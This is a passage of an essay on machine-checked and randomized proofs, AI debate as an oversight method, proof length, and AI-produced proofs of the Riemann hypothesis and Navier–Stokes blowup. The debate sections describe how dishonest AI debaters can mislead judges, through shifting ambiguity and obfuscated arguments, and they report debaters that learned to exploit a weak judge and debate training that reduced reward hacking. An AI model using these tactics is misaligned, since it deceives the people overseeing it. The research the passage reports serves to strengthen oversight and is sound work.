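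Computer scientists had known since the 1970s that if a program can quickly check a certificate for a claim, the claim can be turned into a question about three-colouring. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson could therefore use their colouring protocol to give a zero-knowledge proof of any such claim, assuming only that secure encryption is possible. In principle, Levent Alpöge could have convinced mathematicians that he had a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing them any of it.

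The verifier chose the borders herself, so she has excellent evidence, but she cannot pass it on. A film of the envelopes being opened would convince nobody else, because she and the prover could have agreed beforehand which borders to pick.

### Whether this counts as mathematical knowledge

Mathematicians use random tests but don't accept them as proofs. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), the philosopher Don Fallis looked for a goal that would explain this refusal and found none.

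His main example is Michael Rabin's test for primes, which is a random version of Gary Miller's test but doesn't depend on any form of the Riemann hypothesis. To test a number n, you pick smaller numbers at random and check whether each is a "witness", meaning that a quick calculation with it proves n isn't prime. If n isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so the chance that 20 random choices all miss is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

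Mathematicians do accept trial division, which means dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, as a proof that n is prime. Fallis argues that trial division can be less reliable than Rabin's test, because it needs far more calculations and any of them could go wrong. For example, if n is the product of two large primes, only one of the many divisions comes out exactly, so a single error there makes n look prime. In 20 rounds of Rabin's test, an average of at least 15 would show that n is composite.

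Other explanations fail too. Mathematicians accept very long proofs that probably contain errors, so they can't be demanding absolute certainty. They also accept proof sketches with steps missing, so they can't be asking only for an argument that is certain provided nobody made a mistake. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Fallis said he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed in this way.

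Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, concedes all these points but argues that random tests lack transferability, because their steps alone cannot convince an expert. Someone who runs a random test can print the numbers she tried, but readers must trust that she chose them at random. For example, 65 is composite (5 × 13), but 8, 18, 47 and 57 are not witnesses, so reporting only those four numbers would make 65 look prime. Using a public list of numbers, such as the digits of π, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tester may be able to choose n to suit the list.

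Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test themselves with their own random numbers. He compares this to a proof that uses the fact that 3/10 < 4/13 without explaining it. Readers might check it by cross-multiplying or by comparing decimals, and nobody would object to having to supply their own reasons. Easwaran had anticipated this reply, arguing that rerunning the test gives readers new evidence instead of the author's argument, as repeating a chemistry experiment would. When readers rerun a Lean proof, by contrast, they repeat the same steps.

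Jackson seems right about Rabin's and Freivalds's tests, since a reader who reruns them doesn't need to trust anyone. His reply is weaker for the graph protocol, because a reader can repeat it only with a cooperating prover, which a journal could not archive.

Easwaran allows that random tests can give knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost sure that it will lose, but would believe this just as strongly if it were the winning ticket. The result of Rabin's test, by contrast, depends on whether the number is prime. Easwaran also leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on transferability, since physicists manage without it. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis agrees that the needs of the community matter but denies that transferability justifies rejecting random tests completely. On either view,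 a person who runs the test herself has good reason to believe the result, even if it is never published.

### Debate between AI systems

Few of the claims people want AI systems to justify are about matrices or graphs. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to check claims in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which one won.

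*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a long change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function's steps, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

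Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a fast judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the same class as for interactive proofs. But this result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and found several ways for a dishonest debater to win. One was to make an ambiguous statement and settle on its meaning only after seeing the opponent's reply. They proposed a form of cross-examination for AI debaters, which can be copied because they are software. The judge saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy was saved before the opponent replied, it can't choose a meaning to suit the reply.

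### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't show the judge where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano could not fix this problem.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to find the factors. The number's designers chose it to make that infeasible. Splitting each range into smaller ones only produces more claims of the same kind.

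In this example, the honest side could still point out that the quick test is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano found no such reply for the physics questions their debaters discussed, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them. The debater keeps adding plausible claims, each with about a 50% chance of being false if the main answer is false, until there are many false claims to argue from.

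The judge can't reject every long argument that has no visible flaw, because correct arguments look the same. A dishonest opponent can always claim that a correct argument has a mistake somewhere. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in 10,000 is wrong, a random check has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. In Freivalds's test, one error affects half of the possible checks, but nobody knows how to rewrite an argument about icebergs so that an error in one step shows up in many others.

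One remedy is to make the first debater write out the entire argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate (2026)* analyses a protocol in which the opponent can accept each step or stop and dispute it, and the judge rules only on the disputed step. This works if the first debater can produce every step, but for hard questions the full argument may be too long to write.

### Prover–estimator debate

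Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to avoid obfuscation without requiring the full argument. They call the prover Alice and her opponent, the estimator, Bob:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and states whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

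Alice gains very little from a flaw that she can't find herself. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. Suppose she offers ten claims, and both know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they aren't all true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will probably be off by only 1 percentage point.

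The paper proves that an honest Alice can win whatever Bob does if she can correctly answer every smaller claim that could come up and her argument is stable. It also proves that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that on average stops her from profiting from wrong answers. This second guarantee doesn't require a stable argument, so an unstable argument can cause the judge to reject a true claim but shouldn't cause the judge to accept a false one.

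Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims. It includes a factor of 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. Alice can therefore split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts of an argument can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those claims. When a claim depends on what most studies show and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. But a mathematical proof needs every step. If one of its q steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each has only a 1/q chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails,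 so ρ is q, the highest possible value. The method therefore offers little for ordinary proofs and more for scientific or legal arguments with many independent pieces of evidence.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too delicate or picks one of her claims to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and that the majority decides the question. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she claims only 50 papers,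 a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets him object that the argument is too delicate instead. The drawback is that Alice loses even when exactly 50 papers do support her, unless she can find a less delicate argument.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the opponent does. The protocol can also greatly reduce the amount of checking. For example, an argument with five levels, each splitting a claim into 99 others, ends in about 9.5 billion simple claims. If ρ is 4 at every level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so several thousand runs are enough. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the human judge questions and use the answers.

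### Experiments with real judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* tested people on claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points to 70.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points when people heard from a single AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out that it resembles the ordinary situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

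The largest recent study is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 decisions from people who weren't experts in the subjects, which included mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5:

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
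|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but individual judges still did only a little better afterwards than the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had about half of them begin with a false belief about the topic. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but in most settings debate gave the weaker AI judges no gain comparable to the one for people. The debates were also short, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and didn't follow the recursive protocols that the theorems cover.

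Stronger debaters may make judging harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. In another experiment, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The theorems about debate do not rule this out, because they assume the judge answers the final, simple question correctly.

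## Proof length: whether some results have no proof short enough to follow

Random tests and debates are substitutes for following an argument from start to finish. How often people will need them depends partly on whether the results that machines prove also have shorter proofs.

A proof's length is accidental if a much shorter proof of the same result exists but nobody has found it, and essential if every proof of the result in a given formal system is long. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, makes a similar distinction between proofs that nobody has read and proofs that nobody could read. He puts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the first group, since people can presumably read its 166 pages. He expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs before long, because they are trained to produce proofs that pass a proof checker, regardless of legibility. Training that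 never rewards brevity will produce long proofs whether or not short ones exist, so a long machine proof is weak evidence that the result needs one.

### Why some theorems must have very long proofs

A theory is undecidable if no program can correctly report, for every statement, whether the theory proves it. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that formal arithmetic is undecidable. Any consistent theory that includes formal arithmetic, such as ordinary set theory, is also undecidable.

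It follows that no computable limit on the length of proofs exists. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols. A program could then test any statement:

1. Count the statement's symbols and compute f(n).
2. List every string of at most f(n) symbols.
3. Check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
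4. If one is, report that the statement is provable. Otherwise, report that it isn't.

The list is finite, so the program always finishes with the right answer. No such program can exist, so f can't exist either. For example, some provable statements of n symbols have no proof as short as 10¹⁰⁰ⁿ symbols. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. There are infinitely many such statements, because if there were only finitely many, we could raise the limit to cover them.

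The argument doesn't identify these statements. It also applies to one theory at a time, and a statement whose proofs are all impossibly long in one theory may have a short proof in another. Gödel's speed-up theorem, which he announced in 1936, shows this for a system S for reasoning about whole numbers and a stronger system T that can also reason about collections of them. For any computable function f, infinitely many statements have a proof of some length k in T but no proof in S as short as f(k). Gödel measured length in lines. He published no proof, and Samuel Buss gave the first complete proof of this version in 1994.

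A self-referential statement shows how such a speed-up can happen. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If G were false, S would have a short proof of it and so would prove something false. So if S proves only truths, G is true and every proof of it in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. S can still prove G by checking every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof of G. But this argument for G takes only a few sentences, and a stronger system that can prove S reliable can turn it into a short formal proof.

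### Boolos's inference

Nobody would care about G if it weren't for its length. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example without self-reference. It uses a function f with two inputs and these rules:

```
f(n, 1) = 2
f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
```

The rules make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ. The value of f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

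Suppose that 1 has some property D, and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. Boolos concludes that f(5, 5) has D.

This seems obvious, since you can reach f(5, 5) from 1 by adding 1 often enough. But "often enough" involves the idea of a collection of numbers, and first-order logic, the standard formal logic, only allows statements about individual objects. From these premises alone, a first-order proof has to build up to f(5, 5) in steps. Clever lemmas shorten the proof, but Boolos showed that it would still need at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

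Second-order logic also allows statements about collections, and with these the proof fits on about a page. Let N be the collection of numbers that belong to every collection that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. The first step is to prove that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). The numbers with property D form one of the collections in the definition of N, so f(5, 5) has D.

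The proof is short mainly because of the definition of N. In 2022 Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues reported that automated provers could find a short proof and its lemmas once people had supplied suitable definitions.

The same can happen with results that mathematicians care about. A tree here is a diagram of dots that branches out from a root without forming loops. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that any infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. Harvey Friedman derived a finite version for each whole number n. The Peano axioms for arithmetic are enough to prove each case separately, but as n increases, the shortest such proofs grow faster than f(n, n) in Boolos's example. An argument about infinite sequences proves all the cases at once in a few pages, so the enormous length is essential only for proofs restricted to the Peano axioms.

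### The mutilated chessboard

Remove two opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62? They can't, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and opposite corners have the same colour. The board has 32 squares of one colour left and only 30 of the other. On a smaller board, with B and W for the colours and a dash for each missing corner, the imbalance is eight to six:

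```
- B W B
B W B W
W B W B
B W B -
```

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the full-sized puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. A program can treat each of the 108 places for a domino as a variable that is true if a domino lies there, with conditions such as "at least one domino covers this square" and "these two overlapping dominoes aren't both present". Resolution uses one rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". If repeated use of the rule leads to a contradiction, no covering exists.

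In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the width of the board, while the colouring argument stays two lines long. Armin Haken had found the first exponential bound of this kind in 1985, for the claim that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n. Both puzzles depend on counting, which resolution can express only by working through a huge number of cases.

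The statement of the puzzle doesn't mention colours. Someone had to introduce them, and this concept made a followable proof possible. Other concepts work too. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published a different short argument that programs can find more easily. It uses a system with a stronger rule than resolution. So a program that can only produce an exponentially long proof may lack the right concept.

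### Lemmas as compression

A proof can also become much shorter without any new concept if its author proves something once and uses it repeatedly. Suppose again that 1 has property D and that D passes from each number to the next. To show that 1,025 has D, you could apply this rule 1,024 times. You could also use the rule twice to prove that D passes from any x to x + 2, use that lemma twice to get from x to x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma covers a jump of 1,024, and proving all ten and applying the last takes 21 steps. With thirty lemmas, 61 steps replace more than a billion applications of the rule.

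Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that people can always do without cuts in first-order logic. To eliminate one, you delete the lemma and copy its proof into every place that relied on it. A lemma used a hundred times turns into a hundred copies of its proof, which may contain other lemmas that need copying too. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed that the increase in length can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Boolos's *Don't eliminate cut* (1984) gives an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but is too long to write down without them.

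Such growth occurs in practice. Aryal (2026) calculated in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that some proofs in Mathlib would become 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without their intermediate claims. Even the smaller factor is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These proofs are exceptional, though, and 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib's proofs are used exactly once. These single-use claims make the proofs slightly longer, and reviewers presumably accept them because they make the argument easier to follow.

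### Two very long computer proofs

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and therefore for all whole numbers.

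The two halves of this result have very different certificates. For 7,824, the certificate is a list of colours, which a simple program can check almost instantly. The proof for 7,825 has to exclude all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. Heule and his colleagues used symmetry and logical deduction to rule out vast numbers of them at once. They split the problem into about a million cases, which took two days on 800 processor cores and produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes.

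The result implies that every colouring that works up to 7,824 contains a red pair and a blue pair that each form a triple with 7,825, since otherwise 7,825 could take one of the two colours. Seven pairs form a triple with 7,825, including 625 and 7,800, and 5,180 and 5,865. Nobody knows a short reason why every such colouring must contain such pairs in both colours.

There may be no short proof for 7,825. The threshold depends on how thousands of particular triples overlap, and perhaps no concept summarises that. But people who had never heard the colouring argument could have thought the same about a chessboard program's output, and no theorem rules out a one-page proof here.

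The size of the certificate also depends on what counts as a step. Heule and his colleagues released a 68-gigabyte version from which a computer can reconstruct the full one. If a correct search program and the instruction to run it count as a proof, the text is very short, but the running time is still long. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) cite an even larger, 2-petabyte certificate for a similar problem about sums. They think it plausible that AI provers also produce proofs that people can hardly compress.

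The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most prominent test of that suggestion so far, and it turned out that it could be shortened a great deal. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Volunteers first tried to delete whatever the final theorems didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, shows that the main file is the only one that no other file imports, which helps explain why there was so little to delete. Most of the excess was in the parts the proof used. ITHome reports that the final argument made up 6.6% of the original, while the rest built the tools for it, including established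 theories that Mathlib lacked.

Five days after the original, Anthropic released two shorter versions by Luke Sernau and his colleagues there. The one they wrote for readability has about 300,000 lines of code, and the compact one has about 76,000. Both prove the same results as the original.

Sernau gave only a brief account of the method. He and Claude expanded the definitions until they had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then repackaged the result. This resembles eliminating cuts and then choosing better ones. It exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts also needed new arguments, including one that removed all the material on Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

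So almost all of the original length was unnecessary. The compact version may also be much longer than it needs to be. ITHome quotes a commenter who claimed to have finished about 70% of a different version in 35,000 lines, though nobody has confirmed this.

### What line counts measure

The compact version of the proof by Sernau's team is more than 99% shorter than the original when lines are counted the same way in both. Many reports gave the reduction as 99.6%, which compares all the lines in the original with only the lines of code in the compact version. Including comments and blank lines, the compact version has about 113,000 lines and the readable version about 477,000.

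Line counts have other problems as measures of a proof. An author can put several steps on one line or spread one step over several. A single tactic may produce a proof term with thousands of parts. The count also leaves out Mathlib, which has roughly 2.5 million lines by ITHome's comparison. A reader who doesn't know the relevant Mathlib theorems will have to learn them.

A proof's line count does give some idea of how much work it takes to store, compile and revise. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. ITHome reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. A line count also gives an upper limit on how much Lean code the result needs, but no lower limit.

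Neither figure measures how hard the argument is for a person to follow. Sernau's team used about four times as much code in the version meant for people as in the compact one. When the team released the two versions, no mathematician had read the argument through. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes AI-assisted prose versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. An expert reading ten pages every working day could finish either in less than a year, if the pages were readable and correct.

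### Whether AI systems write longer proofs than they need to

One famous proof can't show how much accidental length is typical of AI systems. Aryal's broader study, published in October 2026, covers 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, along with Mathlib and some smaller collections.

Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof, stripped of its intermediate claims, would become if someone named every repeated passage worth naming. Aryal compared this saving with the one achieved by the claims that the proof's author had chosen. The study measures savings in halvings. Suppose a proof has 800 steps without any claims, the best naming reduces it to 200, and the author's claims reduce it to 400. The author has achieved one of two possible halvings, or 50% of the available compression.

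| Collection | Compression achieved, all proofs | Compression achieved, proofs without automation | Proofs that their claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| AI-written sphere-packing proof | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The third column matters because automated tactics generate repetitive passages that no author has a chance to name. Excluding these passages makes the gap between OpenAI's library and Mathlib smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

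Mathlib is a demanding standard, since reviewers shorten and tidy its proofs before accepting them. The human research projects are a fairer comparison, but there are only 11 of them, from two efforts. The method also detects only exact repetition, so it misses cases where one general lemma could replace several similar passages. Better naming would shorten most proofs only slightly, and would halve the length of only about 1% of those in OpenAI's library. When Aryal treated each project's own theorems as the lemmas, the difference between OpenAI and Mathlib was no longer statistically significant. The study is good evidence that AI systems organise individual proofs less efficiently than people do, but it doesn't show how much someone could shorten a whole project like the Riemann proof.

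Proofs in ordinary prose show a related habit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each, then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

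Two Opus proofs of the same proposition shared, on average, about 68% of everything that either one cited, while an Opus proof and Euclid's shared only 37%. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Euclid. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for Astra, against 314 in Heath's translation of Euclid.

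When Opus took a different route from Euclid, it was partly rebuilding lemmas that it could have cited. About 47% of the items that only Opus cited in these cases were ones on which Euclid's proof already depended through earlier propositions. For example, Euclid proves Proposition 18 of Book V from three earlier propositions, while Opus built a direct argument from the definition of proportion. Telling Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

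Some of the contrast arises because Euclid often uses a definition without naming it, whereas the models were told to list everything they used. An AI judge classified about 68% of the Opus proofs as following Euclid's path but citing in more or less detail than he did, and about 27% as taking a different route. The study also relies on one human text, about fairly elementary mathematics. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow. A proof from definitions takes longer to read, but it may suit someone who hasn't memorised the earlier propositions.

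### Whether an important result could have no followable proof

Any consistent system that includes arithmetic has theorems with no proof in that system short enough to follow. But nobody has shown that this is true of any result people care about in the systems mathematicians normally use. For strong systems such as set theory, the known examples are mostly artificial statements like G. For natural puzzles such as the chessboard, the known lower bounds on proof length apply only to weak systems, and the puzzles have short proofs in stronger ones. Mathematicians haven't been able to prove that the ordinary textbook rules for "and", "or" and "not" ever require exponentially long proofs. Proving that the Riemann hypothesis or the 7,825 result needs a long argument in set theory is therefore far beyond current methods.

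In principle, a computer could determine whether a result has a shorter proof by checking every shorter text. But with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 3,000 characters, so the search is hopeless even for one-page proofs.

People have found followable proofs of a great many important theorems, but this record is a biased sample and looks more encouraging than it should. Until recently, mathematicians could hardly prove a theorem at all unless it had a proof that people could follow, so theorems without one would have looked like open problems. Machines can now prove some of those too, so their successes will be a less biased sample. Finding a shorter proof shows that the length of a machine's proof was accidental, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis within five days. There is no comparable test to show that the length is essential, because years of failed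 attempts to shorten a proof might only mean that nobody has thought of the right concept.

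## Understanding a proof after it has been verified

People can check every line of a short proof and still be unable to explain the theorem. Understanding a proof means being able to summarise its main idea, say which steps matter and which are routine, adapt the method to a new problem, and predict where the method would fail. Defining understanding by these abilities is safer than defining it by a feeling, which is a poor guide. Kempe's readers presumably felt they understood his proof for 11 years, but none of them predicted that his method would fail for countries with five sides.

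William Thurston defended a similar view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). He also listed several ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and the result of applying rules to a formula. These are logically equivalent, but a student who knows only the rules can get the right answer and still be unable to recognize an absurd one.

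Yehuda Rav argued in his 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* that mathematical knowledge lies in proofs rather than in theorems. He compared proofs to the roads of a transport network and theorems to the bus stops. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but work on it has produced methods that number theorists routinely use.

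The two views can conflict over machine proofs. If a proof contains new methods that nobody has extracted, Rav could say that it already holds knowledge, while on Thurston's view it achieves nothing until somebody can think with those methods.

### Three accounts of explanatory proof

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a property that characterises something in the theorem, so that changing the property changes the result. For example, suppose that √2 were a fraction a/b, so that a² = 2b². A square contains each prime factor an even number of times, so the left side contains the factor 2 an even number of times and the right side an odd number, which is impossible. The argument still works if you replace 2 with 5, but not if you replace it with 4, whose square root is a whole number. In 2005 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu objected that some proofs that mathematicians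 consider explanatory don't fit this pattern. Their example was Alfred Pringsheim's treatment of a test for whether an infinite sum is finite.

Philip Kitcher thought that explanation comes from unification, so a proof explains its theorem if it follows one of a small number of patterns that together yield a large part of mathematics. Hafner and Mancosu also objected to this view, citing Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure for determining whether any statement in the elementary algebra of the real numbers is true. The procedure unifies that subject under one pattern, but its proofs are long calculations that explain very little, and mathematicians still look for other proofs.

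Marc Lange argued in 2014 that a proof explains a striking feature of a result by tracing it to a similar feature of the situation. One of his examples uses a calculator's keypad:

```
7 8 9
4 5 6
1 2 3
```

Typing any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives a number divisible by 37, such as 123321. Checking all 16 such numbers one at a time proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. The better proof uses the even spacing of the three digits in each line. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, the number is 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 37 × 33. Lange largely accepts an obvious objection to his account, which is that different features strike different people, so one proof might explain a theorem to some readers and not to others.

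None of these accounts covers every case, but the keypad example illustrates the kind of understanding they are all meant to describe. Someone who has seen the second proof can say what would happen on a keypad with a different layout, which isn't possible from checking the 16 numbers alone.

### The Robbins conjecture

In 1933 Herbert Robbins conjectured that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third can be written like this:

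```
n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y
```

If + means "or" and n means "not", this equation is true. The first part inside the outer brackets means "neither x nor y", and the second means "x but not y". One of them holds exactly when y is false, so denying both gives y. The hard question was whether the three equations imply every other law of Boolean algebra, such as n(n(x)) = x. Tarski worked on it without success. Steve Winker later showed that it would be enough to prove that there are always elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c).

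In October 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved this after a search of about eight days. The proof has fewer than twenty equations. To get an early one, replace x in Robbins' equation with n(x) + y, and y with n(x + y). The second part inside the outer brackets becomes n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)), which equals y by the original equation. The result is:

```
n(n(n(x) + y + n(x + y)) + y) = n(x + y)
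```

The remaining steps are of the same kind but use longer expressions. A patient reader can check them all by hand, so the proof is locally surveyable. But the reader can't tell from it why anyone would choose these substitutions out of the thousands that EQP tried, or what they have to do with "and", "or" and "not".

In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revision of EQP's proof that organised the steps into lemmas. Louis Kauffman rewrote the argument in a notation that puts a box around an expression instead of writing n, which reveals patterns that are hard to see in rows of brackets. These versions help a reader summarise the proof and see which intermediate equations matter, but they help much less with adapting the method or predicting where it would fail. There may be no further idea to find, since EQP searched for equations, not ideas. The most reusable part of the solution is probably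 Winker's reduction, which a person found.

The Robbins proof therefore shows that being able to follow each step of a proof is not enough to understand it. Thirty years later, the proof is still not well understood, although few people have had much reason to work on it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's law of motion to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an outside force f, the main one is:

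```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f
```

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. One version of the Clay Institute's problem is whether the velocity can become infinite, or "blow up", even when the initial flow and the force are both smooth, meaning they have no jumps or sharp corners.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The company ran 10,000 AI agents on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. About 100 of them started with the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and the agents had found blowups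 in those equations after roughly 50 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the computing for the Navier–Stokes problem cost $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof.

The theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, zero outside a limited region of space and time, and a flow that is smooth until time 1 and then blows up. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) adds that the blowup happens at a single point and that the velocity approaches a limit everywhere else.

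OpenAI's agents had to find a flow that blows up under a force that stays finite. You could choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force, but the force usually blows up too. For example, suppose you want x to be 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1, in the much simpler equation dx/dt = −x + f. The force f then has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which is also infinite at t = 1.

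Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give what they call a readable version of the first half of the construction. The strategy has three parts:

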